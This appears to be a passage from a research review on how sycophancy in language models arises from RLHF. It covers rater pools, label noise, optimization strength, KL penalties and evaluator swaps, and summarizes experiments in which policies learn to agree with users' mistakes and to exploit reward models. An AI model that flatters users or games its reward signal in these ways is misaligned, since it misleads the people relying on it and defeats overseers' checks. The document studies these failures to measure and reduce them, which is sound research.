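The effect of adding raters depends on how the experimenter combines their labels. If five raters label each pair and every label goes into the training set separately, the reward model receives the same preference as before, measured more precisely, whereas a majority vote changes the preference. If each of five independent raters has a 30% chance of choosing the sycophantic reply, the majority chooses it 16% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority chooses it 68% of the time. Even with no change in the raters' judgment, voting would reduce sycophancy on topics where most raters spot the sycophantic reply's mistake and increase it where most of them miss it.

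In an early test of what raters miss, Sharma and colleagues sorted 266 misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty. The hardest were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between a correction with an explanation and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. None of them was the mistaken user, and they had no access to the internet or other fact-checking tools. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

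Claude 2's reward model showed a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the sycophantic reply to the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it preferred the sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time, but the bare correction gave no reasons, so this preference may partly reflect detail rather than agreement. The sycophantic replies were also unusually persuasive, because Sharma and colleagues had used a reward model to select each one from 4,096 samples. The results therefore show how evaluators judge very convincing errors and are a poor guide to how they judge everyday flattery.

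Crowdworkers chose the corrections less often as the misconceptions got harder, which suggests that ignorance explains part of the problem, because a preference for agreement alone should affect easy misconceptions too. Experts could rate the same pairs to test this. If they chose the corrections equally often at every level of difficulty, the crowdworkers' errors would mostly reflect missing knowledge. If the experts also favored agreement, using more knowledgeable raters would not be enough to fix the labels.

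Experts may differ from crowdworkers in what they value as well as what they know. Min and colleagues simulated an expert and several non-experts who all saw the same scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weighted them differently. They used influence functions to bring the non-experts' weights closer to the expert's, which raised agreement between their labels by 15.8%. They did not measure sycophancy, and they acknowledge that real experts and non-experts might also score the same reply differently. For false beliefs, this difference in scoring probably matters more than the difference in weights, because a rater who values correctness highly can still miss an error. An experiment should therefore ask raters to judge correctness separately from their overall preference.

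*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that hurried raters may rely on heuristics or superficial features, and advises researchers to set realistic time limits and flag unusually fast judgments. It also warns that a forced choice can hide a rater's uncertainty. An experimenter could randomly give raters 30 seconds or ten minutes for each pair and let them answer "can't tell". Extra time may help little without reference material, because a rater who knows no chemistry cannot tell whether a chemistry claim is true by rereading it. Also varying whether raters can use a search engine under each time limit would show whether they lack time or information.

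### Raters who wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. Some may choose the reply that feels more supportive, even though they do not share the user's belief. Others may share the misconception and choose the reply that matches it, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. They expect self-agreement to be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater then always holds the belief in question. They conjecture that labels from these raters produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than labels from independent raters. They do not test this, and no published test seems to exist.

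A test could have volunteers write prompts that express their real beliefs and then rate the candidate replies, while strangers rate the same replies. If the volunteers favored agreement more than the strangers did, the cause could be self-agreement, but people may also enjoy having their own view confirmed. To separate the two, the experimenter could ask the strangers beforehand what they believe about each topic. If strangers who share a volunteer's misconception rate the replies as the volunteer does, self-agreement is enough to explain the difference. If the volunteers favor agreement even more than those strangers do, they probably also want approval.

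ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect author-rated data on a huge scale, since users judge replies to their own messages. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 used this feedback as a reward, but OpenAI combined it with changes to memory and fresher data, and suspected that the combination had made the model more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's further explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update is therefore not a clean test of the conjecture, because it changed both who supplied the ratings and how much the other rewards counted.

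### Comparing existing pools of raters

Existing preference datasets offer a cheaper comparison, because different people labeled them in different ways. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of HH-RLHF replies in terms of 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held constant, matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences made a reply more likely to win, and was consistently one of the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also helped a reply to win, and no feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

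This regression averages the effect over users who were right and users who were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated these groups. It compared HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on two models' answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment, in which people from five countries choose among four replies. A language model graded how valid each user's claim was and placed each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model matched the majority judgment of three authors on 92% of 299 test items.

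The margin in the table is how often the more agreeable reply was preferred minus how often the less agreeable one was, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

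Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery. That preference can still lead to causal Goodhart if the reward model also rewards agreement with invalid claims. The contrast is sharper in the last row, where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored the more agreeable reply, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one.

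The conjecture about authors would predict that contrast for Chatbot Arena, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Chatbot Arena usually pairs replies from two different models. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had instructions to choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Community Alignment was designed to record diverse values, which may have encouraged its raters to consider the moral side of a reply. The users' claims also differ between datasets. Moving from low to high stakes raises the margin from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but lowers it from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

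The candidate replies also distort the comparison. The two replies were equally agreeable in 70% of Community Alignment's pairs, compared with 52% in Chatbot Arena and 40% in HH-RLHF, and a tie gives a rater no chance to favor agreement. Among the remaining pairs, raters preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The overall difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena therefore comes from the ties. Community Alignment's raters still show less preference for agreement, but it is unclear whether the people, the instructions or the topics are responsible. Giving all three pools of raters the same pairs and instructions would isolate the effect of the people.

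### Errors that raters make together

Labeling companies often check quality by measuring how often raters agree. This works for independent mistakes but can miss a bias that affects everyone on the same shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that long exposure to distressing material, high workloads and poor support could push raters toward replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. Raters with the same employer and schedule might develop this bias together, in which case their labels would still agree and pass the check.

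In a simple version of the model, a share f of labels comes from raters under strain, which raises their probability of choosing the validating reply by δ. The average probability then rises by fδ. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the probability for each by 15 percentage points, the average rises from 50% to 53%. The reward difference grows by 0.12, which, with β at 2, would raise a policy's rate of validating replies from 20% to about 24%.

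Correlation between raters also makes the experiment less precise than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. A researcher who treated all 1,000 as independent could easily mistake one group's week of poor ratings for an effect of expertise or time.

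All these figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters. Much of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation. Strain is predicted to bias raters toward emotional validation, particularly in conversations about distress or loneliness, so it may have little effect on factual sycophancy. An experimenter could test for this bias by showing raters the same pairs at random points in a shift and checking whether their ratings drift within each session. Recruiting each pair's raters from different employers and schedules would also make their errors more independent.

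### From labels to a trained policy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained policies against different automated judges. From 3,602 values that appear in conversations with AI models, they selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Each value had one grading rubric that emphasized it and another that favored its opposite. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, wrote the rubrics from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric that emphasized social harmony still rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections when the user was factually wrong.

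The researchers used each rubric to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for 1,000 steps. They then tested it on prompts whose claims were known to be valid or invalid, using a grader that did not see the rubric. Policies trained on the emphasized rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposite rubrics, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.89%. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew with training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500.

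This is good evidence that a consistent preference in an evaluator can reach the policy, as the shared-bias explanation predicts. The size of the effect is less informative, because the experiment used one 3B model, one training algorithm and values chosen for their likely effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The judges also scored replies directly, so the experiment skipped the step in which a reward model learns from labels.

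Prompt context can have a larger effect than this training did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with a one-paragraph profile of the user placed just before the prompt. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 points, with an average of 7.0. A profile of somebody else made little difference. People writing about their own lives may include more personal detail, so an experiment that varies who writes the prompts should use the same test prompts for every policy.

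Telling raters to avoid sycophancy may not be enough to remove their bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model that was following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward model gave it a positive weight. The paper also measures a "framing gap", the difference between the ratings identical content gets when the user approves of it and when the user disapproves. Penalizing sycophancy narrowed the gap, though some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained. The same measure would suit every arm of the rater experiment because it changes only the user's stance.

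No published study appears to have trained a policy using labels from any of the five arms and then measured its sycophancy. Studies of label flips stop at the reward model. The evidence on expertise comes from crowdworkers' choices, with no matched group of experts. There are no controlled comparisons for the number of raters, the time they are allowed or who writes the prompts.

The closest complete experiment uses a simulated evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned one point. Accepting it earned s points, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility and varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. If all values of s were equally likely, a model that could not see s would earn the same on average for accepting a wrong answer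 as for rejecting it. The false-positive rate of the model trained without seeing s hardly changed, from 47.4% before training to 47.9% after. When the prompts stated the evaluator's suggestibility, the rate fell to an average of 21.6% on test prompts that described a strict evaluator, although three of the nine training runs failed to learn the distinction.

Harris and colleagues mixed suggestible and strict evaluators within each run, so their results cannot show how sycophancy depends on the evaluator a policy trains with. Holding s at 0.5 throughout some runs and at 1.5 throughout others would allow that comparison. Adding random variation around each value would then test the effects of noise and shared bias in the same task.

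## Varying optimization strength and the KL penalty

A sweep over optimization strength keeps the labels and the reward model fixed and changes only how strongly the policy is optimized for high scores. If sycophancy arises because the reward model already gives sycophantic replies higher scores, it should grow even under weak optimization. If it comes from replies unlike any in the reward model's training data, it should appear only after the policy has moved some distance from its starting point, although the two patterns are harder to tell apart than they sound.

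### Running the sweep

With best-of-N, the experimenter doubles N from 1 upward. With reinforcement learning, they save checkpoints during training or train several policies with different KL penalties. Every policy then answers the same held-out prompts. The experimenter records each policy's score from the reward model (the proxy score), an independent measure of its quality, and how often it agrees with mistaken users. They plot all three against KL divergence, then plot quality and agreement against the proxy score.

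Experiments should also record reply length. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt, to make a model less sycophantic. In the simplest version, reward rose at first, but KL divergence kept climbing and the replies shrank almost to the minimum length before training collapsed. A low sycophancy score from such a policy would mean little, because its replies are too short to show much agreement or disagreement.

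Sweeping N in best-of-N takes little compute because one batch of samples can be reused for every smaller N. If the experimenter ranks M samples by score, the chance that the i-th from the bottom has the highest score in a random subset of n is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four samples and n = 2, the weights from lowest to highest are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The weighted average of the samples' agreement estimates the agreement rate of best-of-2.

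The plot needs a point for the unoptimized model, because without it an experimenter could attribute to optimization a tendency that came from pretraining. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open checkpoints from five model families, from the base model to the released one. Every base model shifted its answers toward a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. When the user objected to an answer they had already given, base models mostly kept it, but every post-trained checkpoint dropped such answers more often than its base model did.

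Yao and colleagues also separate the strength of a model's initial preference for the right answer from the user's influence on it. They measure the right answer's lead over the wrong one in log-odds, and then how much the user's claim reduces that lead. The model adopts the wrong answer only if the claim removes the whole lead. Suppose the lead is 2 before training and the claim reduces it by 2.5, so the model adopts the wrong answer. If training raises the lead to 4 and the claim now reduces it by 3, the model keeps the right answer even though the user has more influence than before. Post-training did increase the lead in the tested models, so a falling rate of agreement can hide a growing sensitivity to the user.

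### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

For best-of-N, the KL divergence from the starting model follows directly from the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives a KL divergence of 0.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for best-of-4, 1.8 for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to over-optimize it. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

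Much of that KL divergence may be unrelated to the reward. Suppose a model opens 1% of its replies with "Let's take a look" and training makes it open every reply that way. This change adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, of KL divergence, about as much as best-of-270, without changing how sycophantic the model is. At equal KL divergence, a policy from reinforcement learning may therefore look less sycophantic than best-of-N only because part of its KL divergence comes from irrelevant changes.

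The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted true quality against the proxy score, but reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between the two and later reached a higher peak in quality. The proxy score has drawbacks as a scale for sycophancy, since a one-point gain can come from more agreement or from clearer writing, and different reward models don't share a common unit. KL divergence is still a good scale for comparing runs of a single method.

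### The gold reward model experiment

Most later sweeps follow the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels for so many policies would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one.

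As optimization got stronger, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting model's gold score to zero, the researchers fitted these curves:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here β is a fitted coefficient, whereas Shapira and colleagues use β for optimization strength. α describes how quickly optimization produces gains, and β how quickly those gains erode. Their values differ between the two methods and generally depend on the reward model, although under reinforcement learning α was nearly the same for reward models of every size. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fails near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

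For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about best-of-150. Halving β moves it to 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. In the experiments, larger reward models had smaller values of β, and more training data also helped. Switching to a 6-billion-parameter policy hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

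The researchers interpreted the coefficients in terms of the Goodhart categories. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they took the difference between its slope and α as the regressional loss. They attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when the policy's replies leave the range of the reward model's training data. They expected causal effects to resemble regressional ones, and adversarial effects to be absent because the models were too weak for adversarial strategies. These interpretations rest on fitted curves, and the experiment did not manipulate any of the causes separately.

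The labels in this set-up had no noise, which limits what the results can show about sycophancy. The gold model always marked the reply it scored higher as the better one. (The researchers tried drawing labels at random from the gold model's preferences, but the results were noisier.) The regressional loss in these curves therefore comes from the proxy model's imperfect fit, not from inconsistent raters.

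The more serious limitation is that the experiment treats the gold score as the truth, so it cannot detect errors in the gold model. That model came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, which trained it on human comparisons. If the human raters favored agreement, a policy that became more sycophantic could have earned a higher gold score. A shared bias would raise both the proxy and gold scores, and only a separate check of the facts would expose it. Adapting this design to sycophancy therefore requires separate measures of the reward model's score, the raters' judgment and factual accuracy.

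### What fresh labels should change

The fitted curve for reinforcement learning leads to a prediction about retraining the reward model. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with new labels on the current policy's replies before each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain compared with a single round is βd log k. Because α is unchanged, fresh labels should reduce only the loss that the researchers attribute to extremal Goodhart.

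Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the replies of a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at high KL divergence. The gains shrank after about three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimization remained.

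The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from every round so far, which adds data as well as making it fresher. Runs that used only the newest labels did somewhat worse but also avoided the collapse. Because their dataset did not grow, they are better evidence that freshness itself matters.

Wolf and colleagues also found that when each round continued from the previous policy, a strongly over-optimized policy over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover. A sycophancy experiment should therefore restart from the original model in every round. Otherwise, sycophancy left over from an earlier round could make it look as if fresh labels do not work.

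The study did not measure sycophancy, and its gold model was again correct by definition, so it does not show how the procedure would work with raters who favor agreement.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when stronger optimization makes a policy more sycophantic. In their notation, β is again the optimization strength, r is a reply's reward and A marks agreement with the user's mistake. For the ideal policy, the change in the agreement rate on a prompt is

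Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

where the covariance and the average both use the starting model's replies. Shapira and colleagues show that agreement increases exactly when this covariance is positive. For weak optimization, the change is approximately βp(1 − p)Δ, where p is the starting rate of agreement and Δ is the reward gap.

For best-of-N, the change is

N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than the given reply. U depends only on how the rewards rank the replies, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves best-of-N unchanged. The same multiplication makes reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty ten times as strong. Running both methods can therefore help to show whether a change in the labels has altered the ranking of replies or only the size of the differences between rewards.

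If a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and a reward model scores every agreeing reply 0.2 points higher than every correction, the ideal policy agrees at a rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2β)).

| Optimization strength β | Agreement | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.005 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.33 |

Sycophancy rises steadily in the example, even though the example has no unfamiliar replies and no policy that models its evaluator. A small, constant bonus for agreement is enough to produce this, so a steady rise in sycophancy is not evidence of extremal or adversarial Goodhart.

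The KL column matters for deciding when to save checkpoints in a sweep. A model that initially agrees half the time can reach 100% agreement at a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, slightly more than that of best-of-4. Wolf and colleagues' first-round policies collapsed only at around 200 nats. Sycophancy could therefore be complete long before the over-optimization that most sweeps look for, and a sweep with its first checkpoint at 10 nats would miss the whole rise.

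A constant bonus for agreement can also produce what looks like a sudden change. If the starting model agrees 1% of the time and agreement earns one extra point, the rate is 3% at β = 1, 17% at β = 3, 60% at β = 5 and 92% at β = 7. The log-odds of agreement rise linearly with β throughout, so the jump alone doesn't show that the policy has reached unfamiliar kinds of output or discovered a trick.

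*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a slow start of this kind. It used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B, an open model, for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The policy shifted only gradually over hundreds of steps, which the paper attributes to the starting model's strong tendency to disagree. Before training, the model corrected the wrong answer in two of three sampled prompts. Three prompts are too few to estimate that tendency, but the explanation fits the formula, since the weak-optimization shift is small when p is close to zero.

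When rewards vary within each group, sycophancy can even rise and then fall as optimization gets stronger. In a version of Shapira and colleagues' example, every agreeing reply scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. Starting from 50%, agreement climbs to 71% at β = 1.3, returns to 50% at about β = 2.25 and drops to 20% at β = 3. Agreement rises at first because agreeing replies have the higher average reward, then falls because stronger optimization shifts more weight to the few corrections that score 3. This happens even though the reward model stays fixed and scores no unfamiliar replies.

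### Testing the sign of the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reward gap favored agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?"

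The two instructions may also have changed the style of the replies. The researchers acknowledge that a reward model could prefer the encouraging tone of the agreeing replies rather than the agreement itself. Some prompts also had no mistake to correct. One of the three prompts that the paper presents as randomly chosen asks the model for its favorite color and suggests blue.

The researchers then tested whether the reward gap predicts the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on replies from a separate model without RLHF training. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap. The gap therefore predicts how optimization affects another model's replies, which would be unlikely if the gap came only from the wording of the two instructions.

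A version of the same model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was also more sycophantic than its starting point across all the prompts. This is harder to explain, because the gap was negative on most prompts. The shifts may have been larger on the positive prompts, or the reward used in PPO may have differed from the one in the test. One checkpoint isn't enough to determine the cause.

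These experiments give good evidence that a reward gap drives amplification, but they do not show what causes the gap. A reward model could favor agreement because its raters were biased, because of an accidental correlation in its training data, or because it misjudges replies unlike the ones it was trained on. Best-of-N would amplify the preference in all three cases.

### Mixed results from real training

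Sharma and colleagues ran sweeps on three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy means judging a text more favorably when the user likes it. Answer sycophancy means changing a factual answer to suit the user's belief. Mimicry sycophancy means repeating a user's error, in this case discussing a poem under the wrong poet's name without correcting the attribution.

In "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models", Claude 2's reward model was used to select the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model. As the number of replies grew, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell, while feedback sycophancy rose. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, feedback sycophancy also rose, but so did mimicry sycophancy, which had fallen under selection.

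Sharma and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the details of optimization and leave the interaction for future work. The optimizer may not explain the difference, because the two sweeps also started from different models, and reinforcement learning used its own mix of prompts. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the covariance depends on which replies the starting model produces, so the same reward model can increase sycophancy in one model and reduce it in another. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same starting model and prompts.

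The reward model could still be biased toward agreement even though the curves fall. Sharma and colleagues repeated the best-of-N sweep after adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation given to the reward model, and the selected replies were consistently less sycophantic. In the earlier example with a perfect rater, choosing the better of two replies lowered agreement from 20% to 12%. If the rater gave agreement an extra half point, agreement would fall only to 16%. It would still fall because this bias is smaller than the advantage in quality that corrections have.

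A larger sweep used 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, an ideal evaluator that always preferred truthful replies still selected sycophantic ones about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the samples was truthful. Claude 2's reward model selected sycophantic replies about 75% of the time, so in roughly half of these cases it chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

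In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) changed the reward while keeping the model and the prompts fixed. They asked OpenChat-3.5, an open model, for feedback on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked or disliked each one. UltraRM, an open reward model, then selected the reply it scored highest from up to 32 replies. The selected feedback depended more on the user's opinion as the number of replies increased.

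Papadatos and Freedman next trained a simple classifier on UltraRM's internal activations to detect sycophancy, and subtracted its score from the reward. With this modified reward, sycophancy fell as N increased. The reversal is strong evidence that the direction of the curve depends on what the reward favors, and that stronger selection does not inevitably increase sycophancy. But they did not go beyond N = 32, and much stronger optimization might find sycophantic replies that the classifier misses.

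Including a run with a neutral judge in the sweep also helps separate the effect of a preference from changes that any training would cause. In the training runs by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 39 of the 40 policies ended on the expected side of the neutral policy's average sycophancy score, but 38 of the 40 confidence intervals overlapped the neutral policy's. The consistent direction across runs is therefore more convincing than any single run.

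### What a KL penalty can prevent

In the ideal solution, a stronger KL penalty means a smaller β, which moves the policy back along the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found similarly that, in practice, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved when the penalty was varied. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

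If sycophancy comes from a shared bias, a general penalty can reduce it, but also weakens the pressure toward accuracy, clarity and everything else the reward measures. In the example with a 0.2-point bonus, lowering β from 10 to 1 cuts agreement from 88% to 55%. Shapira and colleagues' alternative is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for agreeing with false beliefs. In this example, subtracting 0.2 returns agreement to 50% at any β without weakening the other pressures. This requires a way to detect when a user's belief is false and when a reply endorses it.

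Early stopping has similar drawbacks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that guarantees true reward will not fall, provided the developer knows how far the proxy can differ from the goal. In the paper's simulations, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

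Kwa and colleagues describe a more extreme failure with heavy-tailed errors, in which the penalty offers no protection because the policy can get a huge reward with hardly any KL divergence. But they also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the ideal policy's quality grow without bound.

Kwa and colleagues looked for exploits that would earn a high reward with little KL divergence. They searched for text strings to which Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string in 1% of its replies would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search therefore found no way to earn a high reward with little KL divergence, although a better search might.

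Neither theorem settles whether a KL penalty prevents sycophancy. A fixed-size bonus for agreement has no heavy tail, so it doesn't allow unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence. The reassuring theorem requires the bonus to be independent of quality, but it isn't, because a reply that endorses a mistake is worse than one that corrects it. A KL penalty can limit how far such a bonus shifts the policy but cannot make the bonus harmless.

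The published sycophancy sweeps vary N or the number of training steps, but none seems to vary the KL penalty. A direct test would be to train several policies with different penalties, then compare each with an unpenalized policy stopped at the same KL divergence. If their rates of sycophancy matched, it would mean the penalty acts like early stopping here too.

### Reading the curves

Karwowski and colleagues show that quality can rise and then fall even when the proxy is a fixed, noise-free formula. They simulated small decision problems with many pairs of true and proxy rewards, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. At first, the policy can improve both rewards. Once it reaches a limit on what is possible, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that limit, which may reduce the true reward.

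The same thing could happen in a reply of limited length. Suppose the evaluator gives one point for a page of explanation and two points for a page of praise, while the user benefits only from the explanation. A policy that starts with neutral filler and follows the steepest increase in reward adds two parts praise for every part explanation. When the page is full, it is one third explanation. The policy can then gain reward only by replacing the remaining explanation with praise. Quality rises and then falls to zero, although the evaluator applies the same biased formula throughout. This might still count as extremal under Garrabrant's definition because of the length limit, but new labels from the same evaluator would not help.

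The table is for experiments that repeat the sweep with several reward models, each trained on a new sample of labels, so that chance errors in one model do not determine the result.

| Curve as optimization strengthens | Evidence against | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rises from the first weak steps | Independent noise; extremal effects, if the reward model's training data came from the starting model | Shared bias, causal Goodhart, a weakness specific to the evaluator |
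| Sycophancy stays low and then jumps | Independent noise | A constant bonus with a low starting rate, extremal effects, discovery of an evaluator's weakness |
| Sycophancy rises with both the proxy score and the raters' scores, while accuracy falls | Reward-model error as the whole explanation | Shared bias, or a weakness that all these raters have |
| Sycophancy and the proxy score rise while the original raters' scores fall | Shared bias as the whole explanation | Extremal effects, or other errors in the reward model |
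| Sycophancy rises and then falls | A constant bonus for agreement | A few outstanding corrections, firmer answers, very short replies |
| Sycophancy falls throughout | A large bonus for agreement on most prompts | A bonus too small to outweigh the better quality of corrections |
| Sycophancy stays flat | A large reward gap of the same sign on every prompt where the starting rate is moderate | Opposite effects that cancel across prompts, or a starting rate near zero |

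## Swapping the evaluator after training

Sweeps over optimization strength can show that a reward model favors agreement, but not where the preference came from. To find its source, an experimenter can freeze a trained policy and have several evaluators judge its replies. The policy may have trained against a faulty reward model, a biased group of raters or people who had too little time to check. Each new evaluator removes one of these possible faults. If the policy's advantage disappears after a particular swap, that helps locate the problem.

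### A ladder of swaps

The policy and its starting model answer the same held-out prompts, including many from mistaken users. Each evaluator compares the two replies with the model names hidden, and the experimenter records how often the policy's reply wins.

| New evaluator | Likely fault if the advantage disappears here |
|---|---|
| A second reward model trained on the same labels | A quirk of the first reward model |
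| The original raters, judging the new replies | An error that both reward models make and the raters do not |
| Raters from a different population | A bias or blind spot of the original raters |
| Experts, or a check against the facts | Something that ordinary raters miss or wrongly reward |
| The same users after they learn the outcome | Expectations that the reply itself created |

Suppose a policy wins 70% of comparisons according to its own reward model, 68% according to a second one, 66% with the original raters and 65% with different raters, but only 45% with fact-checkers. The reward model predicts its raters' preferences fairly well, and the main problem is that ordinary people approve of wrong replies. If the win rate had already dropped to 45% with the original raters, hiring experts would be a poor remedy, because the original raters could see the problem.

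If the advantage collapses under the second reward model, an experimenter should still finish the series, because that model may be the one that is wrong. In that case, the advantage will return when people judge the same replies.

### How far noise alone lowers a score

When a policy is selected on independent noise in an evaluator's scores, it scores lower under any new evaluator than under the original one. The size of this drop is predictable, so an experimenter can check whether the observed drop is larger than noise would explain.

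If two evaluators' scores for ordinary replies to the same prompt are jointly normal with correlation ρ, optimization that raises the first evaluator's average score by z standard deviations should raise the second's by ρz. This holds for best-of-N and for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. In best-of-16, z is 1.77, so with a correlation of 0.6 the second evaluator's average should rise by 1.06 standard deviations, 40% less than the first's, even without any exploitation.

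A new score of 0.2 would need another explanation, but exploitation would be only one possibility. The policy's replies may lie outside the range in which the two evaluators used to agree, which would be an extremal effect. The new evaluator may reward different qualities, or may misjudge unusual replies. To support an adversarial explanation, the experimenter would need to show that the score fell mainly on replies that the first evaluator could not check.

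Noise in the new evaluator pulls win rates toward 50%, as random label flips do. The experimenter can estimate this noise by having the evaluator judge some pairs twice. An evaluator that reverses 20% of its verdicts at random would give the same verdict both times for only 68% of those pairs.

### Reward models that differ only by seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the first swap in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which controls the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The tasks included summarizing Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant.

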